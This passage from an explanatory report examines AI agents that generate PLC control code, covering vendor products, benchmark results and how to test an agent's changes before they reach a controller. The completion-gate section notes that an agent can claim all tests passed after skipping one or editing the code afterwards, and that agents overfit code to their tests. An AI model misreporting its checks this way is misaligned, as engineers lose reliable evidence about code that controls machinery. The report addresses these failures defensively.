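The Copilot works from its own representation of the project. After changing something by hand, the engineer has to send the command `/Update`, or later answers may be based on an outdated version and be wrong. For example, if an engineer adds a second interlock that uses `Motor` and asks where the program uses that tag before sending the command, the answer may omit the new interlock. An engineer who relies on that answer could then change the tag without checking the second interlock.

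The AI Agent has a more elaborate procedure. It came with version 2.05 of the tool, which Rockwell Automation's *Streamlining System Design with AI Agents in FactoryTalk Design Studio* presents as a way to get from a specification to working control logic. The company also recommends it for comparing an existing program with its specification and listing what is missing. Rockwell Automation's *Use the AI Agent to plan and build a project* sets out the steps:

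1. The engineer uploads specifications, diagrams, spreadsheets or exported controller programs.
2. The agent generates a plan, and the engineer asks for changes to it.
3. On request, the agent validates the plan, reviewing it for completeness and correctness.
4. The engineer selects "Execute plan", and a build agent carries it out.

The button in the last step appears only when the project has a validated plan that the agent hasn't yet completed. The build agent then works through the plan. If it can't carry out a step, it stops and gives a reason, and the engineer can have it try again or go back to planning. The engineer can work in other files during the build, and a blue dot marks the plan file while the agent is updating it.

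It is useful for a person to approve the plan before any code exists. For example, a plan for the second conveyor might include the rule "Conveyor 2 may run only while conveyor 1 is running". Someone who knows that the goods travel the other way can correct it at that point. The validation is less likely to catch the mistake, because the same AI system performs it.

Approving a plan does not check the code, and a correct plan can still lead to a faulty routine. Rockwell advises users to always review generated code "before accepting" it, but the documented steps include no separate acceptance of the finished code. The last step, "Finish Session", clears the session history, so an engineer who wants a record of the requests behind a change has to save it first. Rockwell's page does not cover undoing a build or downloading the result.

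In its announcement for the Hannover trade fair, Rockwell Automation described an AI workflow that connects Design Studio with its simulation software, Emulate3D. The workflow runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud with models from Azure OpenAI, and Rockwell expected to sell it from May 2026. According to the Copilot manual, users' conversations are not used to train Rockwell's or Azure OpenAI's models.

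### Rockwell's next product and local models

Many plants with Rockwell controllers still use Studio 5000 Logix Designer, the company's desktop tool. In October 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced FactoryTalk Conductor, software that coordinates AI agents across several engineering programs. At launch it will work with Studio 5000, a controller emulator, Emulate3D and Rockwell's screen software, with a connection to Design Studio to follow. The company plans to sell Conductor from the first quarter of 2027. It presented the software at the SPS fair in November 2026, according to its programme for the event (Rockwell Automation, 2026).

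Conductor customers can use models hosted by Rockwell or other models, including ones on their own computers. In December, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on an industrial computer with no internet connection. A separate program blocks the agent from any file or system that nobody has approved. The demonstration doesn't show how plants would configure these permissions or keep them current.

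A local model keeps the code inside the plant, but it is usually smaller than cloud models, and the small one that Kersting and colleagues tested did poorly. Rockwell trains its models further on its own material. Rockwell Automation (2025) reported that one such model, tuned with data from the Copilot, had better reasoning and responsiveness, but gave no figures for the correctness of its control code.

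Rockwell Automation (2026) expects agents to take on increasingly complex work while engineers remain responsible for oversight, validation and critical decisions, but it doesn't specify when the software will stop for approval.

### KUKA iiQWorks

KUKA has built SemaPLC, the agent system from the previous section, into its engineering software iiQWorks. Tu and colleagues report its use in internal projects and keep this proprietary version separate from the open-source edition. Their account doesn't establish that KUKA's customers can buy the agent.

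The internal version uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two language models whose weights anyone can download. KUKA can therefore run them on its own hardware and keep source code and customer requirements away from outside model services. However, it has to buy and maintain that hardware.

Unlike Rockwell's agent, SemaPLC has no step in its published procedure where a person approves a plan or an edit, because acceptance depends on the recorded checks. Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to tests at the particular plant and to commissioning led by engineers. People therefore decide late, but with more evidence than a plan could offer.

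### Beckhoff, Schneider Electric and CODESYS

TwinCAT 3 CoAgent is the AI assistant for Beckhoff's TwinCAT control software. Innovation Post's *SPS 2025, Beckhoff torna a crescere e continua a innovare* (2025) distinguishes two versions. CoAgent for Engineering generates and optimises code for software developers. CoAgent for Operations monitors a running machine and suggests repairs to service technicians, so it belongs to plant operation rather than project editing. Beckhoff's *Exhibition review* (2026), from March, describes CoAgent as an assistant for developers and planners. For the SPS fair in November, Beckhoff's *SPS smart production solutions* (2026) instead emphasises AI combined with machine control and a new engineering platform called TwinCAT PLC++.

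Schneider Electric is opening its tools to other companies' AI. At the same fair, Schneider Electric (2026) launched a release of EcoStruxure Automation Expert, its engineering and control platform, with open programming interfaces and support for Python and the code editor Visual Studio Code. The company says this makes it easier to connect external AI tools, but it names no agent of its own that edits projects. As with the CODESYS tool server from the previous section, the customer chooses the agent, and the approval rules depend on that agent and on whoever configures the connection.

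### The products side by side

In the table, "not covered" means that the vendor material discussed above does not address the point. Another manual may do so.

| | Siemens: Eigen | Rockwell Automation: Copilot with Project Access | Rockwell Automation: AI Agent | KUKA: agent in iiQWorks (Tu and colleagues) | CODESYS: tool server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads** | TIA Portal project, electrical design files | Project, help texts | Uploaded specifications, diagrams, spreadsheets and exported programs | Declarations, block interfaces, project conventions | Project tree, code, library documentation |
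| **Writes** | Programs, tests, screens, drive, hardware and network settings | Programs, routines, reusable blocks, tag names | Project contents set out in the plan | The requested control logic | Code, objects, channel assignments, device settings |
| **Waits for a person** | Engineer reviews the result; whether edits are in the project by then is not covered | When somebody enables Project Access; no confirmation of single edits described | Before executing the plan; no confirmation of single build steps described | No approval of edits in the published procedure; engineers lead commissioning | Depends on the connected AI application and its settings |
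| **Undo** | Not covered | Yes, for the last change | Not covered | Not covered | Limited; CODESYS recommends version control |
| **Download to a controller** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Loads test copies into a running controller environment; plant controllers not covered | Has commands that act on a connected controller |
| **Where the model runs** | Siemens' cloud service | Azure OpenAI | Azure OpenAI, according to the announcement of a related workflow | Company hardware | Wherever the chosen AI application runs it |

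The download row has the most gaps, although a download is the step that changes the machine. An agent may still have a function that no statement mentions. The third-party server TiaCommander deploys programs through Openness, so the interface alone wouldn't prevent a Siemens agent from doing the same. A buyer should ask each vendor whether the agent can start a download and whether an administrator can disable that function.

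### How good are the productivity figures?

In the launch release, Siemens claims that Eigen completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80% higher solution quality and 50% greater engineering efficiency. Siemens attributes these figures to projects at more than 100 companies in 19 countries, but doesn't explain in the release which tasks it timed, how it chose them, or whether the time includes the engineer's review. The 80% figure is the hardest to interpret because Siemens doesn't define solution quality, which could refer to compile errors, style violations or faults on the machine.

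The claims have also changed as they were repeated. In April, Siemens wrote that it had piloted Eigen with over 100 companies, and by June those companies were described as "using" it. The list of gains that Stroh reproduced lacks the "up to" before the 80%. In October, JC reported the efficiency and quality gains but said that they vary with the context of use.

Even if the figures are accurate, an agent shortens only the part of a project that it performs. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and the agent does 40 hours of that work four times as fast. Those 40 hours become 10, and the project takes 70. If an engineer then needs 10 more hours to review the result, the project takes 80 hours, a fifth less than without the agent. Even at five times the speed and with no extra review, the agent would have to take over 62.5 of the 100 hours to halve the total.

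The customers' accounts in the release are more concrete, though Siemens selected them. Prism Systems, an American company, reported that it can create, modify and import SCL code in seconds, which presumably doesn't include the time to read the code. An unnamed builder of automotive production lines said it cut the time to introduce new engineers from weeks to days because they could ask the agent which blocks control a station. Answering questions carries less risk than editing code, since a wrong answer leaves the project unchanged. In April, Rockwell Automation (2026) claimed that its workflow "dramatically shortens" engineering and commissioning, but gave no measurement.

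Tu and colleagues report an average cut of 45% in PLC development time for KUKA. The figure comes from reports on several internal projects, and the developers work for the companies that built and use the system. Tu and colleagues put the programming and debugging of a typical custom project at about one person-month, so a 45% cut would save about nine working days. That is plausible for a system that writes, compiles and tests code by itself. But they don't state how many projects the average covers, how much the results varied, or what they compared the projects with. If engineers estimated how long the work would have taken without the agent, the reported saving depends on those estimates.

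Tu and colleagues also quote an engineer whose customer ordered all the programs for an installation on the day before a holiday. His team finished the code in one day instead of working overtime. Commissioning had not started when he gave this account, so the code had not yet run on the customer's machine.

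## How often is the control code that agents write correct?

How often agents write correct control code depends on what counts as correct. Tu and colleagues tested their agent system, SemaPLC, on isolated program blocks. Almost all of the blocks compiled, and 72.6% met at least four fifths of their stated requirements. When the agent's code had to run inside a project, it scored 52.2 out of 100 for agreement with a reference program. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested generated code on simulated machines, where programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones.

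Tu and colleagues compared SemaPLC with three earlier research systems. LLM4PLC (2024) returns errors from a compiler and a verification tool to the model, and a user guides the corrections. Agents4PLC (2024) divides planning, coding and checking among several agents. AutoPLC (2025) looks up similar programs and suitable library functions, then repairs the code using compiler messages. Each system ran on the same seven language models, so the choice of model can't explain the differences in their results.

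### Compiling

Getting code to compile is the easiest step for an agent, because the compiler's messages point to the faulty lines. According to Kersting and colleagues, AutoPLC's developers originally reported that 60% of its programs compiled across TIA Portal and CODESYS. In the newer test by Tu and colleagues, 99.2% of SemaPLC's isolated blocks compiled, compared with 85.5% when the agent ran without its tools and PLC-specific instructions.

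Kersting and colleagues also trained a small model, which needs only 10 GB of graphics memory, on programs that GPT-4.1 had written and the Mitsubishi compiler had accepted. With retrieval, 86% of the small model's programs compiled, compared with 87% for the much larger GPT-5. Because the training examples were chosen for compiling, the compile rate doesn't show that the small model can control a machine as well as GPT-5. In *LLM4SFC*, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) also judged generated sequential function charts by their syntax and structure, without running them.

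### Meeting stated requirements

A property is a requirement precise enough for software to check, such as "if `Overload` is TRUE during a scan, `Motor` is FALSE at the end of it". A model checker examines every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach. It either proves the property or finds a sequence of inputs that violates it. In the conveyor program with the start condition last, it would find that pressing the start button during an overload violates the property.

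Tu and colleagues applied this method to 117 isolated blocks with 607 properties, about five per block. The agents saw the written requirement but not the properties. A block passed if the checker proved at least 80% of its properties. The table shows the percentage of blocks that passed for three of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | SemaPLC | SemaPLC without tools and instructions | Agents4PLC | AutoPLC | LLM4PLC |
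|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.5 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.1 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 59.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 44.4 |
| Mean of seven models | 72.6 | 55.3 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 30.2 |

SemaPLC had the highest pass rate with every model, but its lead varied. With GPT-5.5, it passed three more of the 117 blocks than AutoPLC. Its tools and instructions helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash most, almost doubling its pass rate.

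A block can pass without being correct. A block with five properties passes if it satisfies four of them, and the one it fails could be the rule that stops the motor during an overload. The share of blocks that meet all their requirements may therefore be lower than 72.6%.

The scores are also lower because Tu and colleagues count a property as failed when the checker can't determine whether it holds. In a separate collection of 1,293 SemaPLC programs, the checker left almost a quarter of the properties undecided. It decided none of the 174 properties for the 32 programs that contained a switch-on timer. Some blocks that failed may therefore have been correct, especially those with timers, which are common in machine control.

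The tasks also contained errors. They came from a benchmark that the Agents4PLC developers had published. PLC engineers audited it for Tu and colleagues and found faulty properties in 43 of the 117 tasks. Some properties used a wrong constant, so a correct program would fail, and others were always true, so any program would satisfy them. After a further review, the team had revised 53 tasks in total. All the systems in the table were tested on the repaired version, so the comparison between them is fair, but earlier results are hard to compare with theirs. Kersting and colleagues, for example, cite a success rate of up to 68.8% from the original evaluation of Agents4PLC, which covered 23 tasks.

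### Connecting the right blocks

Engineers in refineries, power stations and other process plants mostly select tested blocks from a library, connect them and set their parameters, rather than writing algorithms from scratch. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the automation company ABB that automates this work. It starts from a control narrative, a prose document that explains how each section of a plant should work. The language model selects the blocks, identifies the control strategy, makes the connections and sets the alarm limits. Conventional software then draws the function block diagram.

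Customers' narratives are confidential, so the ABB team used a language model to write ten new ones from textbook descriptions and plant drawings. Experienced engineers checked that the new narratives were realistic. They have 65 sections and cover plants such as a coking refinery, a steelworks and a paper mill. GPT-5 produced a diagram for each section, and scripts compared each one with a version experts had reviewed.

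GPT-5 identified the right control strategy in every section, made 98.6% of the connections for that strategy correctly, and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters as the narrative required. For the other five, it made up a value or missed one that the narrative gave.

These percentages cover only part of each diagram. In one section, for a fertiliser plant, acid may flow into a reactor only while the reactor's level is between 20% and 90%. The comparison includes the numbers 20 and 90 and the main connections of the controller that keeps two inflows in proportion, but not the OR and NOT boxes that turn a high level into a command to stop the flow. Koziolek and colleagues reasonably excluded such logic because engineers can write it correctly in many different ways. As a result, the scripts compared an average of about three connections per section, while some diagrams had more than 60.

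Koziolek and colleagues also didn't test the diagrams against simulated sensors and valves, which they list as a weakness. They argue that the approach is still safe because the library blocks are already tested, the model has little freedom, and plants test all logic before using it. The tested blocks rule out many errors, but an interlock depends on the logic between the blocks, and a mistake there can leave the acid flowing even if every block works as designed.

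The team also tried the system on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt factory. They report the same quality for self-contained sections that have a single control strategy and no step-by-step sequence, but they give no figures.

### Behaving correctly inside a project

For their second test, Tu and colleagues turned 65 sections of the same ten narratives into the project tasks mentioned earlier, in which an agent adds Structured Text to a supplied project. The agent never saw the reference program for a task. They then ran the resulting code.

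SemaPLC's code compiled inside the project in 89.4% of the tasks. The harder part of the test runs the new program and the reference on the same inputs in up to six scenarios. One represents normal operation, some push a measured value beyond its limit, and another inverts the on/off inputs. The score for each scenario is the percentage of outputs that match the reference exactly, and the task's score is the average over its scenarios. A program that doesn't compile, load or finish gets zero.

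Suppose a task has four outputs and two scenarios. All four outputs match in normal operation, but only three match during an overload, because `Motor` stays TRUE. The scenarios score 100 and 75, so the task scores 87.5, although the motor runs when it should stop. The score can also be too harsh, because a program that solves the task in a different but acceptable way may lose points for a slightly different value in one output.

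SemaPLC averaged 52.2 over the seven models, and AutoPLC, the best of the earlier systems, reached 31.4. Tu and colleagues don't report the share of programs that were correct, but since no task can score below zero, SemaPLC's average means that at most 52% of its programs matched the reference on every scored output.

| Model | System | Compiled in the project, % | Text check, 0–100 | Behaviour when run, 0–100 |
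|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AutoPLC | 95.4 | 66.5 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SemaPLC | 89.2 | 81.2 | 57.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoPLC | 95.4 | 75.5 | 21.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | SemaPLC | 95.4 | 88.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | AutoPLC | 98.5 | 88.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | SemaPLC | 100.0 | 84.1 | 65.4 |
| Mean of seven models | LLM4PLC | 58.7 | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| Mean of seven models | Agents4PLC | 71.2 | 71.7 | 30.3 |
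| Mean of seven models | AutoPLC | 81.5 | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Mean of seven models | SemaPLC | 89.4 | 81.6 | 52.2 |

A compile rate can mislead a buyer. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AutoPLC's code compiled in 62 of the 65 tasks and SemaPLC's in 58, but SemaPLC scored higher for behaviour, with 57.4 points against 45.7. Those scores count failed builds as zero. For only the programs that compiled, the average is about 64 for SemaPLC and 48 for AutoPLC. With GLM-5.2, both systems' code compiled equally often, but SemaPLC scored almost three times as high for behaviour.

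With GPT-5.5, every SemaPLC program compiled, but the score was only 65.4. The compiler had no errors left to report, so further repairs based on its messages wouldn't have raised the score.

The text check in the table searches the code for required calls, constants and other features without running it. It too was a poor guide to how the code behaved. Among the three earlier systems, LLM4PLC had the best average on the text check but the worst average when its programs were run. A text check can easily miss an error like the wrong setpoint in the coking-refinery task.

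Tu and colleagues also report that SemaPLC with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced correct values in 54.1% of the checks and wrong values in 24.4%. The remaining 21.5% had no value to compare because the program didn't run or the required output was missing. Most of the wrong values appeared when an input was beyond its limit. That may be because the test contains more scenarios of that kind, but these are also the situations in which operators rely on the control system most. The score doesn't measure whether alarm and fault outputs were correct.

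The ABB figure of 98.6% and SemaPLC's 52.2 points come from the same plant descriptions, but they aren't directly comparable because the models, languages and blocks differ. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured. Koziolek and colleagues left out the logic between the main blocks, and an error in that logic affects the outputs as soon as the program runs.

### Doing a job on a simulated machine

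A program whose output signals match a reference can still fail to control the equipment correctly, so Kim and colleagues connected the generated programs to simulated machines. In these simulations, each output changes the state of the equipment, and the new state determines the next sensor readings. In their example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes more slowly than expected, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises and leaves the workpiece behind.

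The benchmark has 100 tasks, such as positioning a table or moving parts between stations. Each task runs under several conditions, such as faster or slower devices, giving 473 cases. Kim and colleagues based the tasks on patterns in 2,201 files from real automation projects, and four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions. Easy tasks involve one basic function, such as gripping a part, medium tasks combine several functions in one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment or space.

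GPT-5.5 wrote each program in a single attempt, without tools. Its programs completed 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but only 25% of the hard ones. The hard tasks also have more inputs and outputs, so shared equipment may not be the only reason for the drop. Time pressure explains little of it, since GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points when Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline.

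Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately from task success. In their benchmark, a violation means breaking one of the task's stated rules, for instance by moving an axis without the required interlock. In the hard motion tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a rule in 65% of the cases that ran. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed 758 cases, but 71 of those included a violation that a check for task completion alone would have missed.

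Kim and colleagues then adapted the four research systems to their benchmark and ran each with GPT-5.5. The token figures in the last column come from a smaller set of 18 tasks. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| System, all with GPT-5.5 | Cases completed, of 473 | Cases with a violation, % of those that ran | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt without tools | 289 | 19 | 11,500 |
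| LLM4PLC | 274 | 19 | 48,300 |
| Agents4PLC | 250 | 18 | 73,100 |
| AutoPLC | 298 | 16 | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 262 | 19 | 523,900 |

None of the systems was consistently better than the single attempt. AutoPLC completed nine more cases and SemaPLC completed 27 fewer, but both differences could be due to chance. SemaPLC used about 45 times as many tokens.

This seems to contradict Tu and colleagues, but differences between the two studies explain part of the disagreement. SemaPLC is designed to fit code into an existing project, and the simulated machines had no existing project. Kim and colleagues also used only GPT-5.5, the model with which SemaPLC had its smallest lead over the earlier systems on the project tasks, scoring 65.4 points against 63.6 for Agents4PLC. They may not have got the best performance from the systems either. They had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its written description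 because the published software was incomplete. Still, Tu and colleagues found that SemaPLC's tools and instructions raised GPT-5.5's pass rate on isolated blocks by ten points, while Kim and colleagues found no such benefit on the simulated machines.

The systems' own checks also accepted many programs that didn't work. SemaPLC's checks passed for 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs completed only 58% of their cases. The same thing happened with an Agents4PLC program that had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The sensor `X22` becomes TRUE once the receiver has the workpiece, but the agent took it to mean that the receiver was ready. Its program waited for `X22` before opening the gripper, so the gripper never opened. The program still passed the model checker because the agent had derived the properties to check from the same misreading. An agent could make the same kind of error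 about the direction of travel in the conveyor example.

The simulation doesn't include contact forces or deformation, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared its behaviour with measurements from real equipment. They wrote correct reference programs for all 100 tasks, so the failures weren't due to impossible tasks.

### Code that fits only the cases it has seen

Agents often correct their code until it passes a set of tests. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) provide indirect evidence of what such code does in situations the tests don't cover. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to reconstruct lost programs from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs, without source code or written requirements. After each attempt, software replayed the recorded inputs and showed Claude some of the mismatches between the program's outputs and the recorded ones. It checked each program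 at most three times.

Chang and Khan tried this on 47 programs by other developers, each with a recording of 4,000 scans, or nearly seven minutes. Of the reconstructed programs, 43 reproduced their recording exactly. With new random inputs, 25 of 45 still matched the original on every scan. The researchers then designed inputs to trigger rare events, such as a reset after a fault or a counter reaching its maximum, and only 12 of the 47 matched. One reconstructed pulse generator matched the original throughout the recording, but on only 13% of scans with these inputs.

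Most errors were in program branches that the recording had never reached. When the model also received a recording of rare events, average agreement on fresh inputs of that kind rose from 80% to 98% across 31 programs. The missing information had been a bigger problem than the model's coding ability.

An agent that works from a written requirement has more information than these recordings contained, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. But it can have the same weakness. If its tests never include an overload during a restart, passing them doesn't show whether the program handles that case.

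### From benchmarks to an agent on sale

None of these studies tested Siemens' Eigen, Rockwell's agents or any other commercial agent in the form that customers buy, so the results can't show how often a particular product writes correct code. They are still useful to a buyer, because the products use similar language models and similar loops of writing, compiling and correcting.

The tasks also differ from much of the work such a product would do. In all these tests the model wrote new code, so none measured how often an agent damages a working program while changing it, which is the main risk when it edits an existing machine's project. The two larger tests of running code used only Structured Text, so they provide little evidence about ladder diagrams. The 65 project tasks are based on just ten plant descriptions written by a language model.

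Most of the favourable figures come from the teams that built SemaPLC and the ABB system. Both teams have published their test material, so others can check it. Kim and colleagues, who did not help build SemaPLC, got less favourable results for it, but they ran it only once per task.

Language models give different answers to the same request, and Tu and colleagues didn't repeat their runs. Kim and colleagues ran the single attempts without tools three times. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 49% to 56%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 61% to 63%. SemaPLC's leads of two or three points with GPT-5.5 could therefore be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for its average lead of 20.8 points on the project tasks, especially since it came first with all seven models.

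The models are also improving quickly. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 2% of the cases, and GPT-5.5 completed 63%. Newer models are already available and may well score higher. The hard tasks will be the most useful measure of further progress, because even the best single-attempt result on them was poor.

These studies also don't report how often an engineer's first draft would pass the same tests. Programs written by people contain mistakes too. Chang and Khan found that two of the original programs in their collection broke rules set by the people who wrote them. One allowed a capacity to be set below the number of items already counted. The score of 52.2 points shows that an agent's code needs testing, but without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether it needs more testing than a colleague's.

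## How should an agent's change be tested before it reaches a controller?

Before a change goes to a controller, somebody should run it with forced inputs and compare its outputs with values that the agent didn't choose. Code review, compilation and similar checks should come first because they take little effort and catch many errors, but code can pass all of them and still set a wrong value. The last step is a test on the real machine, which is needed because no simulation includes everything about it.

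Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what the plant needs. A program can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements are wrong or incomplete. Most checks an agent can run by itself are verification.

### Checks that don't run the program

In a specification review, a person or an agent reads the requirement next to the code and looks for omissions and contradictions. Tu and colleagues gave SemaPLC a checklist for this step. The agent follows each required signal through the program to its output and checks that some line of code sets that output. It checks whether a limit means "above 90" or "90 and above", and what the program does on the other side. Other items cover faults, such as whether a controller would keep regulating with a broken sensor.

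A review can find an omission that the compiler accepts, such as an output that the code never sets. But SemaPLC's agent reviews its own code, so the result depends on how well the agent has understood the requirement.

The next test is compilation, but a program that compiles can still behave incorrectly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 301 programming tasks in Structured Text and compared the programs' outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across four methods of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly throughout, so about one in seven of those that compiled was wrong or failed to run. When the models wrote the code in a single attempt, the difference between the percentage that compiled and the percentage that behaved correctly was under 4 points for the shortest programs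 and 24 points for the longest.

Static rules are patterns that software can search for in the code without running it. Typical rules report an output that two different blocks write to, a variable that nothing reads, or a comparison between incompatible units. A static rule could also catch some of the errors that Chen and colleagues found, such as calling a function block before assigning its inputs for the current scan, which makes the block use the values from the previous scan. Static rules are quick and treat every program alike, but they contain no information about the particular plant, so general rules can't be used to check, for example, that a low flow leads to a setpoint of 500.

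### Model checking

Model checking, described in the previous section, can cover input combinations that nobody thought to test. But it proves only the properties somebody has written down, and it works only if the software can translate the program.

PLCverif, the checker Tu and colleagues used, proved or disproved none of the 174 properties of programs with timers, mainly because it didn't support the patterns in the code or failed to translate them. An engineer who sees a report with no violations should therefore check how many properties the checker proved or disproved.

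Newer tools handle timers better. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes a model checker for ladder diagrams that gives each scan a duration in milliseconds, so timers advance with the scans. The checker's results agreed with PLCverif's on all 207 program variants that both could check. Its proofs about time depend on three conditions on the controller's clock and the timers' preset values. When the developers deliberately broke one of these conditions, a real run exceeded a time limit that the checker had proved.

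*ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) extends this approach to Structured Text. PLCverif's main method checks only a fixed number of scans ahead, but the newer tool can show that if a property has held for several scans in a row, it must also hold in the next one, which covers a program that runs indefinitely. The developers tested the tool on only eight programs, so it isn't clear how well it works on the program for a whole machine.

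Model checking can also take too long. When Kim and colleagues ran Agents4PLC on their 100 simulated-machine tasks, the model checker reached its 120-second limit on 69. Model checking is well worth trying on a small block with a few important rules, but engineers will mostly have to rely on tests for a complete project.

### Running the program with forced inputs

A runtime test loads the program into a controller, usually a simulated one, sets the inputs and records the outputs. SemaPLC uses a separate test copy, so the additions that let it force inputs stay out of the delivered code. The agent derives the scenarios and expected outputs from the written requirement, and the software releases the forced inputs after each check.

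The coking-refinery task mentioned earlier shows why this step is necessary. A low flow requires a setpoint of 500, a transmitter fault requires 2,500, and the fault has priority. In simplified form, a correct program could look like this:

```
Setpoint := NormalSetpoint;
IF LowFlow THEN Setpoint := 500; END_IF;
IF TransmitterFault THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
```

The last assignment takes effect, so the fault has priority. Both conditions can easily hold at once, because a failed transmitter may report no flow.

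Both faulty versions described earlier compiled: SemaPLC's first attempt, with one fixed value for both situations, and Agents4PLC's, with the low-flow value assigned last.

| Forced inputs | Required setpoint | SemaPLC's first version | Agents4PLC's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow only | 500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Transmitter fault only | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Both | 2,500 | 2,500 | 500 |

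Only the low-flow value of 2,500 in SemaPLC's version comes from a reported run. The other values follow from Tu and colleagues' description of the code.

Each faulty version gets two of the three rows right. A tester who forced only the fault, or the fault together with a low flow, would miss SemaPLC's error. Forcing each input separately would miss the error in Agents4PLC's version. The test has to include every combination of inputs for which the requirement gives a different reason.

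Tu and colleagues report that SemaPLC's repaired version gave the right results for a low flow and for a fault. They don't mention a run with both inputs forced together.

How an output is wrong also helps locate the error. In SemaPLC's instructions, an output that never changes points to missing wiring in the program, a changing but wrong value points to the logic inside a block, and a late change points to a timer or signal edge detection.

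Testers must also decide how often to record the outputs. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a row of four bits should shift by one place and take in a new bit at the front. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, copied the bits in the wrong order, so the new bit spread through the whole row and `1111` became `0000` instead of `0111`. Two scans later a reset cleared the row, and from then on the faulty program matched the reference again, so a test that recorded outputs only after the reset would have missed the error.

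This program would pass a test that checks only the final state. Of 157 programs that behaved wrongly, checking only the last scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. An error that lasts two scans may not matter for a slow valve, but it can make a counter wrong for the rest of the shift. Recording every scan adds little overhead in a simulation.

A simulated controller can differ from the real one. Chang and Khan compared their own software for running control programs with two open-source systems and found several errors in theirs. One difference remained after they corrected these. Converting a duration of three seconds to a number gives 3 on one system and 3,000 on another, because the standard doesn't specify the unit and manufacturers choose their own. Kim and colleagues found the same disagreement in 13 of 5,570 comparisons. This is a good reason to use the controller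 manufacturer's simulator, with the same software version as in the plant.

### From a simulated plant to the real one

When testers force inputs, they choose the sensor values. In a simulation against a plant model, those values depend on what the program does, so the test can catch a program that waits for something that will never happen.

Kim and colleagues found many failures by running programs on simulated machines after the programs had passed SemaPLC's own checks. The programs completed only 58% of their cases and broke a stated safety rule in 81 of the 414 cases.

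A plant model simulates only what somebody has put into it. A model without contact forces, for instance, can't show a part slipping from a gripper. A program fully tested against a model can therefore still encounter faults that the model left out, such as a sticking valve. Rockwell Automation promises that its workflow with the simulation software Emulate3D will produce a "fully tested controller project" before anyone installs hardware, but its announcement includes no test results.

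A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces the simulated controller with a real one, while the plant remains a simulation. Chang and Khan used recordings from such a testbed, where a Siemens controller ran a simulated water-treatment process. The test shows whether the program finishes its scan in time and whether the input and output modules react as expected. Simulations often can't show this because they run on a virtual clock. Chen and colleagues, for example, advance the time by a fixed amount per scan and note that real timing must be measured separately. The equipment is expensive, so this test makes most sense where timing matters to the millisecond or where a mistake could wreck a machine.

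The last two tests take place on the machine itself. In a factory acceptance test, the builder demonstrates the machine to the customer before delivery. In a site acceptance test, the customer checks it again after installation, with the plant's wiring, network and product. Only these tests can reveal that an electrician has connected two sensors the wrong way round or that a full pallet takes longer to stop than an empty one. They leave many rare faults untested, because people hesitate to provoke a jam or an overload on a new machine.

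A change to an existing machine gets no factory acceptance test, because the machine is already in production. Anything not tested in simulation has to be tested during a planned stop, which may last an hour.

### The completion gate

An agent can report that all tests have passed when it has skipped one, or when it has edited the code since. A completion gate prevents this. It is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that accepts a change only when recorded checks of its current version have passed. SemaPLC's gate works as follows:

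1. The developers specify in advance which checks are required and what counts as passing.
2. The software runs each check and logs the verdict. If the agent reports a pass that the log of tool calls doesn't support, the check counts as not done.
3. When the agent edits the code, the software cancels all earlier verdicts, including the passes.
4. If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages and may try a repair, up to the limit of two per check described earlier.
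5. Before delivery, the software compares hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file, and changing a single character produces a different one. The hash of the delivered file must match that of the version that last compiled.
6. The software also makes sure that the log contains a test with forced inputs and that no test addresses remain in the code.
7. If everything is in order, the software accepts the change. If the repairs or the overall budget run out first, it reports the task as incomplete and lists the verdicts.

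In the refinery task, the agent had to compile and test the program again after changing a single value. This rule avoids relying on the agent to judge which checks its edit could affect, though it seems wasteful for such a small change. Evidence from general software supports the rule. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 successive requests in Python projects. When the agents got a chance to repair each failed request, they completed more chains, but the share of chains in which they broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

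Chen and colleagues tested the gate independently by rebuilding SemaPLC with GPT-4o and running it on their 301 tasks. Without repairs, 32% of the final programs were correct. Allowing one repair per check raised this to 46%. Allowing a second fixed three programs but broke three others, so the share stayed at 46%. A low limit on repairs therefore seems sensible, at least for GPT-4o.

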